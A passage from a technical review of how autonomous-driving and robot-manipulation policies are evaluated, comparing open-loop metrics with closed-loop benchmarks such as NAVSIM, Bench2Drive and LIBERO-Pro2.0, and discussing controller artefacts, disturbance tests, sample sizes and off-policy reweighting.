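NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, EP measures its progress relative to a rule-based planner, and C measures comfort. A safe and comfortable plan with 80 percent of the possible progress scores 0.92 in any lane, while a plan that leaves the drivable area scores 0 even if it otherwise follows the human's path closely.

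*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of recorded-data test with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA with 220 short routes. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. For seven planners, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, which is too weak to distinguish from chance, but the seven values it prints give about −0.14. Leaving out TCP, the planner with by far the largest error, changes the recalculated correlation to +0.37, so among the other six, planners with larger errors tended to drive slightly better.

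The NAVSIM score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best results for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. Wang and colleagues argue that it drives too cautiously, so it incurs penalties for slowness in closed loop.

That explanation doesn't fit their data well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both drove better in closed loop. The version of Bench2Drive used for these figures also reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score. SafeDrive may fail for some other reason that doesn't show up in a single 4-second plan.

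The correlation of 0.90 is also uncertain. With eight planners, a rough 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Adding only the scores for drivable area and progress gives the same 0.90, so we can't tell from this sample which parts of the NAVSIM formula matter. Wang and colleagues took the numbers from published tables, in which planners differ in their sensors and network size as well as their planning method. Closed-loop scores for the same planner can differ by about 5 points between runs, which is more than the gap between several neighbouring planners in the ranking. *Driving on Registers* (2026) notes that NAVSIM's second version adds scenes that start from shifted and rotated positions.

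### Updates that look better and drive worse

Companies retrain planners on new recordings and must then decide whether to release the updated planner. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated this decision in *Continual Drive* with nuPlan data. They used a planner called PlanTF to stand in for a deployed system and trained it further on seven groups of scenes in turn. They ran each of four training methods on three streams, which differed in the order of the groups or the random seed, to produce 12 updated planners.

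One study compared 12 updates to a learned driving controller with the original, using 5,120 recorded samples and 20-second closed-loop simulations. Six of the updates had a lower displacement error than the original, but all 12 did worse on all four closed-loop measures (a driving score and a pass rate, each with replayed and with reactive traffic). In one run, an update reduced the displacement error over 8 seconds by 1.5 metres, while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454.

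These counts rely on single estimates, and many of the individual losses were too small to establish on 56 test scenes. For example, the interval for the drop from 0.528 to 0.454 includes zero. The 12 runs also share a starting planner and a set of scenes, so they are not independent. But in a check on 630 scenes, every updated planner tested again had a lower closed-loop score.

Displacement error still ranked the 12 updates in much the same order as the closed-loop score (rank correlation 0.77). It also flagged all four of the badly failed updates of a second system, Diffusion Planner. But a measure can rank updates well and still be wrong about which ones are improvements. Suppose every update makes a planner worse at recovering, which the recordings don't test, and this lowers every closed-loop result by the same amount. The ranking stays the same, but an apparent gain can turn into a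 loss.

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should use recorded data to detect collapses and closed-loop tests to decide whether to release an update. Developers relying on displacement error alone would have approved six updates that did worse in the study's closed-loop tests than the planner already in service.

### The case for recorded-data tests

Researchers still use recorded data because tests on it are quick, safe and repeatable. According to Wang and colleagues, a closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours per model. A recording also contains real camera images, whereas a simulator has to generate its images. Researchers therefore still use displacement error with new datasets. For *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded 32 kilometres of driving through a motorway work zone and scored planners by their distance from the recorded path and by how often their plans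 crossed an obstacle.

Better measures can get more information from the same recordings. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of a driving network on longer CARLA routes than the 2018 study used. The two most promising older measures did worse than before. Thresholded relative error correlated at 0.56 with driving score, and the left, right or straight measure at only 0.22.

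The proposed measure gives more weight to errors where the network is uncertain. It comes from running the network several times on the same image, with some units randomly switched off each time, and multiplying the error by a power of the variance of the outputs. This gives more weight to rare and difficult moments, which have little effect on an ordinary average because most of the driving is easy. The correlation rose to 0.69 with this measure, and to 0.80 when the uncertainty estimate came from several separately trained networks.

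The measure also did better than the NAVSIM score on these variants, so the 0.90 that Wang and colleagues found may not carry over to other planners. But the measure has drawbacks. It combines several errors using adjustable weights, which may inflate the result if they were tuned on the same networks. In tests with a small remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, plain action error predicted the driving score better than the uncertainty-weighted version.

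The strongest evidence that open-loop loss can track driving quality comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models of one design and varied their size, the amount of data and the computing power. The data covered 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The training loss fell as a power law of the computing power, and results in closed-loop simulation improved with it. Wang and colleagues give the form of the closed-loop relationship as

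$$\eta(C)=aC^{b}+K_\eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is the failure rate, $C$ the computing power, $b$ a negative exponent and $K_\eta$ a floor that more computing doesn't remove. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a smaller planner. As its training data grew, open-loop losses, collisions and failures to reach the goal mostly followed power laws.

### Why a predictor fails across model families

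The failure rate depends on how often a policy makes errors and on how much the closed loop amplifies them. Tests on recorded data measure only the errors. In an invented example, the failure rate is the open-loop error times an amplification factor, which is 10 for one family of models and 2 for another. With the same open-loop error, a model from the first family would fail five times as often as one from the second.

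| Model | Open-loop error | Amplification | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A, small | 0.010 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Family A, large | 0.005 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Family B, small | 0.020 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Family B, large | 0.010 | 2 | 0.02 |

Halving the error within a family halves the failure rate, but the small B model fails less often than the large A model despite having four times the error. The families may amplify errors differently because one receives the car's own past motion as an input, which encourages it to copy that motion, or because one trained on examples of recovery. PlanCNN, which receives no information about the car's own motion, fits this account. It had the lowest open-loop score of the four learned planners but by far the best closed-loop scores. Adding the car's past motion to a version of PDM-Open without the centreline raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered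 its score among reactive traffic from 51 to 38.

Controllers that share an architecture can still differ in amplification. The networks in the 2018 CARLA study were all variants of one design, yet error predicted their success poorly, presumably because they differed in loss, camera views and exposure to recoveries. The 12 PlanTF updates also shared a design but differed in what they had learned last. Waymo changed only the scale of training and kept the rest of the setup fixed. More computing power then improved both loss and driving, so a drop in loss was a good sign of better driving. The same drop might not be a good sign if it came from adding a new input.

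### Noise added to recorded frames

A common test of robustness adds fog, blur or random noise to recorded images and measures how much the policy's output changes. It misses the same failures as other open-loop tests. If the noise makes the example car's steering wrong by one degree in every frame, the effect on the car's path depends on whether the error is always in the same direction, as it might be with a smear on the lens, and on whether the policy corrects the car's position.

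Take one policy that never responds to its own offset, and another that steers back by five degrees for each metre off centre and by one degree for each degree of heading error. With the same speed, wheelbase and frame rate as before, a simple model of the car gives these results:

| Policy | Error always to the right | Direction random in each frame |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its offset | Leaves the lane after 1.7 seconds | Typically reaches the lane edge after about 3 seconds |
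| Steers back | Settles 20 centimetres off centre | Typically stays within about 6 centimetres of the centre |

All four cases have the same mean error of one degree on the recorded frames. That score understates the danger for the policy that ignores its offset, because its errors accumulate. It overstates the danger for the policy that steers back, because the car drifts only until the correction cancels the bias. With a correction of five degrees per metre of offset, this happens 20 centimetres from the centre.

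Tests that draw fresh noise for each image can also miss failures because the resulting errors tend to partly cancel, whereas a dirty lens or low sun affects every image in much the same way for a while. Even when a policy appears to ignore a faulty sensor in a recorded test, it can lose that robustness in closed loop, as happened with Malili's robot arms.

Noise can also weaken the policy's correction, which barely shows in recordings of careful driving. Suppose fog reduces the second policy's response from five degrees per metre to one. If the human driver stayed within 10 centimetres of the centre, the fog changes the steering on recorded frames by at most 0.4 degrees. In closed loop, the same one-degree bias would push the car towards an offset of a metre, which is outside its lane.

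## How is robustness tested with the loop closed?

A closed-loop test lets the policy act and scores the result. In the fog example, a tester could start the car half a metre off centre and time its return. In the simple model, a car that steers back five degrees for each metre off centre gets to within 10 centimetres of the centre in 1.8 seconds. At one degree per metre, as in fog, it takes about 10 seconds, a difference that recorded frames barely show.

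### One run, step by step

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has become the standard closed-loop benchmark for camera-based driving policies. Each of its 220 routes centres on one difficult situation. At the start of a run, the CARLA simulator places the car on its route and sets up the other traffic. The policy receives camera images and a navigation signal, and usually returns a short path, which a separate controller converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator then moves the car and the other road users, which can react to the car, and renders the next images from the car's new position.

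This loop repeats until the car finishes the route, strays more than 30 metres from it, stands still for three minutes or runs out of time. The driving score over $n$ routes is

$$\text{DS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\prod_j p_{ij},$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed and each $p_{ij}$ is the penalty factor for one infraction. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists the factors: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for any other collision, and 0.70 for running a red light, failing to give way, driving too slowly or taking more than four minutes over a scenario.

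A car that hits another vehicle, later runs a red light, and finishes its route scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. If it had got stuck just before the light, after 80 percent of the route, it would have scored higher, at 80 × 0.60 = 48. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that this effect is strongest on long routes, where a policy with a constant infraction rate can lose points by driving further. Bench2Drive's short routes limit the problem.

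CARLA's own leaderboard has replaced the product with a different penalty, which *Safety2Drive* (2025) gives as

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ counts infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their severity, for instance 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), the change encourages policies to complete their routes. No policy had scored above 6.8 out of 100 on the previous version. The table shows both scores for a car that hits one vehicle in every fifth of a long route.

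| Share of route completed (%) | Score with multiplied penalties | Score with the newer penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes without any infraction, so running a red light lowers it as much as hitting a pedestrian. The driving score has two versions. Wang and colleagues note that the planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 on the version that penalizes slow driving and 73.86 on the version that reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit.

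### The software between the policy and the car

Bench2Drive's default controller does not always follow the policy's path. It calculates one steering angle towards a point on that path and another towards the next navigation point, and it uses the second angle if it is smaller or if the tracking error is large. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that in some scenarios the second angle replaced the policy's steering in more than half of all frames. The controller then corrects drift that the policy might not have corrected, which can hide a failure that a closed-loop test should reveal. It can also cancel the policy's swerve around an obstacle.

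Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a second problem in the navigation points. In the training data these were typically 5 metres ahead of the car and moved smoothly, but in the test they were roughly ten times as far away and jumped. The test therefore introduced an external shift. They corrected both problems in turn and ran two planners on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive.

| Planner | Default score | Controller follows the policy | Navigation points also corrected |
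|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 | – | – |

Much of UniAD's score evidently came from the controller. The program in the last row drives at 5 metres a second towards the next navigation point and ignores everything else, yet it scored within five points of both planners. With only ten routes, VAD's gain of seven points could easily be chance, but UniAD's loss of 34 is probably too large to be.

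The benchmark's comfort score had a simpler flaw. It rated each second of a run separately, so every second spent standing still was rated comfortable. Across eight policies, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. Scoring comfort per metre driven reduced the correlation to 0.06.

The choice of controller can affect results in other tests too. *G2DP* (2026) describes nuPlan runs in which a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback controller, tracks the planned path. In *LaWanle*, a benchmark of turns at junctions, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed the controller in one simulator, and their own policy then completed half as many turns.

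### What responds to the policy?

Simulators differ in how much of the world changes when the policy does something unexpected.

| Type of simulator | Camera images | Other road users | Typical artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine (CARLA) | Drawn from the car's current position | Scripted, can react | Artificial images and few kinds of scene |
| Recorded objects, replayed (nuPlan) | None | Repeat their recorded movements | Collisions with drivers who would have braked |
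| Recorded objects, reactive (nuPlan) | None | Follow a simple rule | Traffic that may be too forgiving |
| Reconstructed real drives (NeuroNCAP, HUGSIM) | Rebuilt from recordings for the car's current position | Recorded or scripted | Damaged images away from the recorded path |

Waymo's simulator Waymax also works with recorded objects, which the policy receives as positions and speeds. Such simulators run fast, but they can only contain what the recording car's sensors picked up. If that car followed a lorry that hid a cyclist, the cyclist is missing from the simulation, and a policy that pulls out drives through the empty space where the cyclist was. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using drone recordings, which capture the whole street from above.

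In their results, the type of simulated traffic also changed which planner scored higher. PLUTO, a planner that combines imitation with rules, scored 37 in unfamiliar cities when the traffic replayed its recorded movements and 63 when neighbouring vehicles followed the IDM rule. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored 48 and 50 under the same conditions. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that the rule-following vehicles leave more room than the real drivers did, which would help PLUTO's rules make up for its imitation errors.

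To reconstruct a drive, software fits a three-dimensional model of the scene to the recorded images and renders it from wherever the simulated car goes, so the simulation still looks like real streets. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) describes missing image regions and misshapen vehicles in views that the original cameras barely covered. These faults appear when the car leaves the recorded path, which is also when policy-induced shift begins. A tester therefore has to determine whether a failure there came from the unfamiliar position or the damaged image.

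NeuroNCAP uses such reconstructions to put another vehicle on a collision course with the car. UniAD crashed in 89 percent of these runs and VAD in 93 percent, according to Gao and colleagues. Theocharous and colleagues trained SparseDrive and UniAD further on artificial near-collisions. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent. UniAD's errors on recorded data fell substantially, but it avoided only slightly more collisions.

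### Noise in the controls

Letting the policy drive is not always enough to test recovery, because an accurate policy on an easy route may never get into trouble. The second of Shift & Drift's two tracks therefore adds errors to the car's acceleration and steering commands in nuPlan. One kind of error is independent at every step, like a jittery actuator. The other is correlated over time, like a crosswind, and follows

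$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\theta x_k\Delta t+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the error at step $k$, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\epsilon_k$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Canevaro and colleagues set $\theta$ to 2 per second, so an error fades over about half a second.

They use the same values of $\sigma$ for both kinds of error, but at a given moment the correlated error is typically only about half as large as the independent one ($\sigma/\sqrt{2\theta}$ compared with $\sigma$). The correlated error still affects the car more. Over $t$ seconds, independent errors in the steering rate shift the steering angle by about $\sigma\sqrt{t\,\Delta t}$, while correlated errors shift it by about $\sigma\sqrt{t}/\theta$, which is 1.6 to 2.2 times as much at 10 to 20 steps a second.

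The first track, by contrast, changes the surroundings. Its 1,182 scenes come from four German cities and San Francisco and include many more pedestrians and cyclists than those in nuPlan. The table gives the scores with replayed traffic and the strongest noise.

| Planner | nuPlan, no noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise | New cities, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 94 | 88 | 87 | 73 |
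| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 93 | 68 | 63 | 37 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 76 | 70 | 48 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 90 | 63 | 53 | 37 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84 | 52 | 43 | 34 |

Four of the planners score within four points of each other without noise, but range from 53 to 87 with correlated noise. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted out of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed near the centre. CaRL learned by driving in the simulator, with rewards for progress, safety and comfort, which the score also measures. Canevaro and colleagues don't separate the effect of that reward from that of practising in closed loop.

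The results from the new cities are harder to interpret. PDM-Closed follows fixed rules and has no training data, yet it lost 45 points, so part of every planner's loss probably comes from harder scenes. The scoring also differs. The human drivers' paths scored only about 65 in these cities under nuPlan's usual limits, so Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several limits, including how far a car may leave the drivable area.

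### A few degrees at a junction

Adding noise throughout a run tests how well a policy copes, but doesn't identify which errors it fails to correct. Gao and colleagues studied single errors in their benchmark of 269 ordinary turns, taken from three simulators that reconstruct real drives (HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey). Six released policies completed 36 percent of the turns on average. Four of them also had NAVSIM scores, and 86 to 95 percent of their plans on that benchmark's turns had succeeded under a stricter rule. Replays of the human drives completed 88 to 100 percent of the closed-loop turns. When a policy failed, the car most often left the road or hit something beside it, and few failures involved another vehicle.

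On HUGSIM, each policy drove every turn from eight slightly different starts, for example half a metre to one side or three degrees off course. Most policies passed from some starts and failed from others on 23 to 41 percent of the turns. The policies had usually corrected their heading and speed by 10 metres before the junction, so the starting error itself rarely caused the failure. Failing runs diverged from successful ones inside the junction, where a new heading error appeared and grew.

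Gao and colleagues tested whether heading errors cause failures by rotating the car 4 degrees at the junction entry, using turns that the policy normally completed. Three policies then failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. For each policy, only one direction of rotation caused failures. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

They also tried the reverse on failed turns, rotating each plan to cancel the car's current heading error. This rescued 7 of 10, 9 of 19 and 20 of 42 turns in three groups, while rotating by the same angle in a random direction rescued 0, 2 and 1 in the same groups.

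The contrast with random rotations is strong evidence that an uncorrected heading error caused many of these failures. The failure rates are rough, since 3 failures in 17 turns are compatible with a true rate from 4 to 43 percent. The comparison also does not show that heading matters more than position in general, because a car 4 degrees off course is 70 centimetres off after 10 metres, much more than the 5-centimetre shift.

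### Disturbances during a robot's task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* applies similar tests to simulated robot arms on eight tabletop tasks. Some of its 20 runtime disturbances move the target object, while others block the camera or interrupt the robot's actions. Across 17 policies, they lowered the success rate by an average of 26.5 percentage points. They also changed how the policies ranked. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 without disturbances (97.8 versus 93.3 percent), but less often with them (70.1 versus 73.8 percent).

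The same change can have quite different effects before and during a run. One policy succeeded 56.7 percent of the time when testers moved the receiving container beforehand, and 29.2 percent when it moved partway through. With camera changes, the same policy succeeded 6.3 percent of the time when the change came beforehand and 60.8 percent when it came during the run, perhaps because the policy had already completed part of the task with a normal view.

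A policy may survive a disturbance because it reacts or because its original plan still happens to work. To separate these cases, LIBERO-Pro2.0 repeats the runs with the camera image frozen at the last frame before the disturbance. If $S$ is the success rate, the benchmark computes

$$G=(S_{\text{disturbed, live}}-S_{\text{disturbed, frozen}})-(S_{\text{normal, live}}-S_{\text{normal, frozen}}).$$

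Across five policies, the average of $G$ ranged from −19.8 to −4.1 points, but $G$ can be negative even when live images help. When the object moved, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4 percent of the time with live images and never with frozen ones, yet $G$ was −46.1. Live images must therefore have added 51.5 points without the disturbance. With the disturbance, success was so rare that feedback could hardly add more. The four success rates behind $G$ are easier to interpret than $G$ alone.

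Taking new images more often did not reliably improve success. For five disturbances, the average success rate was 21.6 percent when policies carried out their whole planned sequence of actions before taking a new image, 24.1 percent when they carried out half, and 19.2 percent when they carried out an eighth. Some policies did better with frequent images and others with infrequent ones, so a low success rate after a disturbance does not by itself show that a policy takes images too rarely.

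A further experiment paused the robot after each disturbance. For four of five policies, this raised the success rate by 19 to 28 points, bringing it close to or slightly above the rate without disturbances. It is unclear why pausing helped so much, because it doesn't undo lasting changes such as a moved object. Returning the arm to its earlier position had almost no effect on those four policies.

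Results under combined disturbances also need careful checking. In one pair of static shifts, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 69.6 percent of the time under the first and 94.2 percent under the second. If the two shifts caused failures independently, it would succeed about 66 percent of the time under both. It succeeded 12.5 percent of the time, and the other four policies scored between 9.2 and 12.9 percent. These rates are all close to one in eight, and the test has eight tasks, so the combination may have made seven of them nearly impossible for any policy, even though reviewers had checked each shifted task individually.

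### Do simulated rankings hold elsewhere?

A simulator can be useful even if its success rates are wrong, as long as it ranks policies correctly. SIMPLER, a 2024 set of simulated manipulation tasks that copy real robot set-ups, measures ranking errors by the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80, 70 and 30 percent of the time in reality. If the simulator swaps the first two, the differences are 10, 10 and 0, which average 6.7 points. If it swaps the last two instead, the average is 26.7 points.

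Gao and colleagues ran seven policies, including their own, on the turn benchmark in three simulators. The rank correlation of pass rates was 0.61 between AlpaSim and Odyssey, about zero between Odyssey and HUGSIM, and −0.76 between AlpaSim and HUGSIM. Part of the disagreement arises because policies do better on the benchmark their developers used. The five policies whose developers had trained or reported results on one of the three benchmarks completed 64 percent of the turns there and 36 percent on the other two. The correlations are imprecise because HUGSIM could clearly separate only 4 of the 21 pairs of policies. Still, a ranking from one simulator is weak evidence about the ranking in another, and presumably about the ranking on real roads.

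Real-robot tests avoid this problem, but each run takes time and someone has to reset the scene. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes one large team that does 50 real runs per policy, task and condition, and 200 in simulation. The evaluators don't know which policy is running, and they try all the policies in random order from one starting arrangement before changing it. RoboArena, a shared evaluation project, has run hundreds of double-blind comparisons at seven institutions, but reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

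Fifty runs leave a policy's true success rate quite uncertain. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) describes this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which is $\text{Beta}(s+1,\,n-s+1)$ after $s$ successes in $n$ runs if every success rate was equally plausible beforehand. After 45 successes in 50 runs, there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate is between about 79 and 96 percent. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) applies the same method to two policies for a pancake task, one with 15 successes in 18 runs and the other with 11 in 17. The second policy still has an 11 percent chance of being the better one.

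### How many runs?

Suppose a tester wants to find out whether one policy's success rate of 90 percent is really higher than another's 85 percent. The usual standard is a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs for each policy is then about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

With $p_1=0.90$ and $p_2=0.85$, this comes to about 680 runs. Halving the difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ would roughly quadruple that number. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs would probably not appear in 680, so finding it takes a deliberate search.

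Pairing can save many of these runs. If both policies start from the same states, only the starts where one succeeds and the other fails help tell them apart. If they differ on 10 percent of starts, about 310 pairs are enough for the same comparison. Learning Dexterous Manipulation gives 57 pairs for a difference of 20 percentage points, which matches the usual formula if the policies differ on about 30 percent of starts.

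Repeated starts on the same turn are not independent tests. Eight starts on each of HUGSIM's 99 turns make 792 runs. If outcomes on the same turn have a correlation of 0.5, these runs carry as much information as $792/(1+7\times0.5)=176$ independent ones. The turns also come from only 22 places, which reduces the number further. Similarly, support for a claim that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects it tried, so 100 attempts with one new cup provide little evidence about other cups.

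A tester can also stop early when the difference between policies is large. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every few runs would produce too many false positives, so sequential methods correct for the repeated testing. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports needing up to 70 percent fewer runs than with a fixed sample size. It also reports that giving partial credit, such as points for grasping an object before placing it, distinguishes policies sooner than recording only success or failure.

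### A protocol for testing recovery

These results support a paired test, in which both policies run from the same starting conditions, with and without each disturbance. The simulator should draw the random numbers for traffic separately from those for the policy, so that a change in one doesn't alter the other. The tester should first check that a disturbance of zero reproduces the original run exactly, as Gao and colleagues did.

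Each disturbance should be tested at several sizes and in both directions. Gao and colleagues' own policy failed 1 of 27 turns after a rotation of 2 degrees towards the inside of the turn, 5 after 4 degrees and 6 after 6 degrees, but none of 26 after a rotation of 4 degrees towards the outside. Testing only the outward rotation would have made the policy look robust. Brief and lasting disturbances also need separate results, because the planners in Shift & Drift performed differently under each.

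For each run, the tester records when the car or arm returns to normal and stays there, which for a car might mean within 10 centimetres of the lane centre. Some runs never recover, and leaving them out would make a fragile policy seem to recover quickly. It is therefore better to report the share of all runs that recover within a fixed time, such as five seconds.

Failures need to be sorted by cause, because different causes need different repairs. On HUGSIM, some policies mostly left the road, others did not take the turn, and one usually stalled, but each of these counts as one failed turn. It can also be unclear what an overall score measures. Two policies have the same overall HUGSIM score of 0.46, although one completes 51 percent of the turns and the other 68 percent. That score depends mostly on reactions to vehicles that the benchmark inserts into the scene. The number of turns a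 policy reaches also matters, because a car that leaves the road at the first junction never reaches the second. On Odyssey, the released policies never reached 16 to 40 percent of the turns.

Finally, the same policy should repeat the disturbed runs with its camera images frozen. If it recovers just as often, its success did not depend on seeing the disturbance, and the test should use a harder one.

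## Can a partial or learned simulation replace full closed-loop runs?

Closed-loop runs are slow because each input depends on the previous action, so the steps must run one after another. Researchers have tried to avoid this delay by rendering a few off-path views in advance, reweighting recordings, and letting the policy act inside a learned video model. Every such substitute has to provide information that a recording lacks about what happens in the states the policy reaches by itself.

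### Views rendered in advance

The rank correlation of 0.90 that Wang and colleagues found applies to NAVSIM's first version, which scores a single plan for each recorded frame. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, which adds a test of recovery. Before testing any planner, the software reconstructs each scene in three dimensions and renders camera images from about a dozen new positions. The positions surround the point the human driver reached after 4 seconds, at intervals of half a metre sideways (up to 2 metres) and 5 metres along the road. Each position gets a heading and a recent motion history from a similar human drive.

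The planner first plans 4 seconds of driving from the real frame. A simple model of the car follows this plan while other vehicles react by the IDM rule, and the outcome receives a score $s_1$. The planner then makes a separate plan from every rendered view, which gives scores $s_2^i$. The final score is

$$s_1\sum_i \hat w^i s_2^i,\qquad \hat w^i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x^i-\hat x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

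where $\hat x$ is the point to which the first plan led, $x^i$ is the position of view $i$, the weights add up to 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1.

If the example car's first plan drifts right at 9 centimetres a second, it ends 36 centimetres off centre. With distances in metres, the view from half a metre to the right then gets 57 percent of the weight, the centred view 33 percent, and the view from a metre to the right 8 percent. Most of the second score therefore depends on whether the planner steers back from roughly where its own drift would have taken it.

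Cao and colleagues compared this score with 8-second closed-loop results in nuPlan for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89 ($R^2 = 0.8$), compared with 0.83 ($R^2 = 0.7$) for a single plan. Each scene needed about 13 plans instead of 80, and the planner could make the second-stage plans in parallel. The planners ranged from programs that continue the car's current motion to trained networks, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. The planners also received exact maps and vehicle positions, so the comparison didn't involve the rendered images.

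In a separate check, a camera-based planner trained only on real images scored 62.3 out of 100 on the original frames, 61.0 on rendered copies of those frames and 44.2 on the off-path views. Rendering itself evidently lowered the score only slightly, and most of the drop probably came from the unfamiliar positions. On the public leaderboard, the lane-keeping score of DrivoR, one of the best camera-based planners, fell from 94.8 in the first stage to 56.0 in the second.

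Gao and colleagues object that a policy still never sees a view that its own plan produced. All the views lie near the human driver's path, and the weights only select among them. If a first plan ends 3 metres to the side, the view from 2 metres gets nearly all the weight, although the car would be a metre further out. The weights also ignore heading. A car that arrives in the right place but points 4 degrees off gets a view with some human driver's heading, and errors of that kind made policies fail turns in Gao and colleagues' own experiments. The test also does not follow an error beyond the second plan.

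It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The four models that did well on NAVSIM's turns completed only 9 to 68 percent of turns in closed loop. But Gao and colleagues score DrivoR at 90.1 on NAVSIM's second version, while Cao and colleagues' leaderboard scores it at 54.5. The higher score probably comes from applying the newer scoring formula to single plans. If the NAVSIM turn scores were also calculated that way, the gap between them and the closed-loop results reveals a weakness of single-plan tests, and we still don't know how well the second stage would have predicted the failures.

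### Reweighting recorded runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from recordings of an old one, without simulating anything. Let $\mu$ be the policy that made the recordings and $\pi$ the one under test. The probability of a whole run is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which depend on the world. If the world responds to both policies in the same way, the transition probabilities cancel, and the run is

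$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

times as likely under $\pi$ as under $\mu$. Multiplying each run's total cost by its $W$ and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of $J(\pi)$, as long as $\mu$ sometimes takes every action that $\pi$ might take.

The trouble is the product. Suppose that in every state the squared ratio of action probabilities averages 1.1 over the actions of $\mu$. Whatever happened earlier, the last step then multiplies the expected value of $W^2$ by 1.1. The same is true of the step before it, and so on back to the first, which gives

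$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2]=1.1^{T}.$$

After 100 steps, or 20 seconds of driving in the example car, the second moment of $W$ is about 13,800. Since $W$ averages 1, its standard deviation is about 117. By a common rule of thumb, the number of recordings divided by the second moment gives the equivalent number of direct runs, so matching 50 direct runs would take about 690,000 recordings.

Two similar policies can produce an average of 1.1. If both add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one degree to the steering, their average steering angles need to differ by only 0.31 degrees. In that case the median recording gets a weight below 0.01, and about one recording in a thousand accounts for half of the expected total weight. A set of 500 recordings more often than not contains none of those, so the estimated cost is usually too low. If the new policy is deterministic and actions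 are continuous, it almost never repeats a recorded action exactly, so every weight is zero.

Marginal-ratio estimators avoid the product by weighting individual states instead of whole runs. With $c(s,a)$ for the cost of one step,

$$J(\pi)=T\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu,\,a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_\mu(s)}\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,c(s,a)\right].$$

If no state is more than 10 times as frequent under the new policy as under the old one, the second moment of these weights is at most 11 in the example above, at any horizon. This limit on state frequencies is the same coverage condition as in Spencer and colleagues' Goldilocks regime. But the ratio $d_\pi/d_\mu$ is unknown, so one has to learn it from the recordings, using the fact that visits to a state must come from the states that precede it. That requires inputs that capture the full state and a function flexible enough to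 represent the ratio. If the new policy drifts into views that the old one never recorded, the ratio is infinite there and reweighting can't help.

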